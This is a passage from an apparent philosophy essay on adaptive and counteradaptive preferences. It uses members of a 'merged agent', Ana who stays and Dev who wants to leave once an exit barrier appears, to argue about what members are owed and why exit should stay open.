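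Other replies also try to avoid the insult. Begon holds that a preference can be a poor guide to what someone is owed without being irrational, and cites Khader's point about a malnourished mother who feeds her children first. The mother may judge her own interests well, because she cares more about her children or expects them to support her later, but she is still entitled to enough food. A regulator could similarly tell Ana that her contentment doesn't settle what the merged agent owes its members, without doubting that she is right to stay. *Adaptive preferences in medicine* recommends asking how a preference came to make sense to someone, given the world she lives in, before judging it in isolation, which at least starts with Ana's own explanation.

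### When the wish to leave depends on the barrier

Dev, another member, had never thought of leaving until the merged agent introduced a two-year notice period. Now he talks about little else. His wish to leave may be counteradaptive, meaning that he wants to go because he can't. A test given only to members who say they want to stay would miss him, and the merged agent's critics might cite him as proof that it holds people against their will.

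Opening the exit tests his wish as well as Ana's. If he no longer wants to leave once the notice period falls to a week, the barrier probably produced his wish. In the experiment that gives a random half of the members an easy exit, the fall from 90% to 70% could combine 25 members in every hundred who stop wanting to stay with 5 who stop wanting to leave. The closed exit would then have shaped the wishes of 30 in every hundred, more than the 20-point difference suggests.

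A refusal has to meet a lower standard than consent, so the merged agent should still let Dev go. Keeping the barrier would only strengthen his wish to leave. The agent could guarantee him the right to return on the same terms within a few months, in case he finds that he only wanted to be able to leave.
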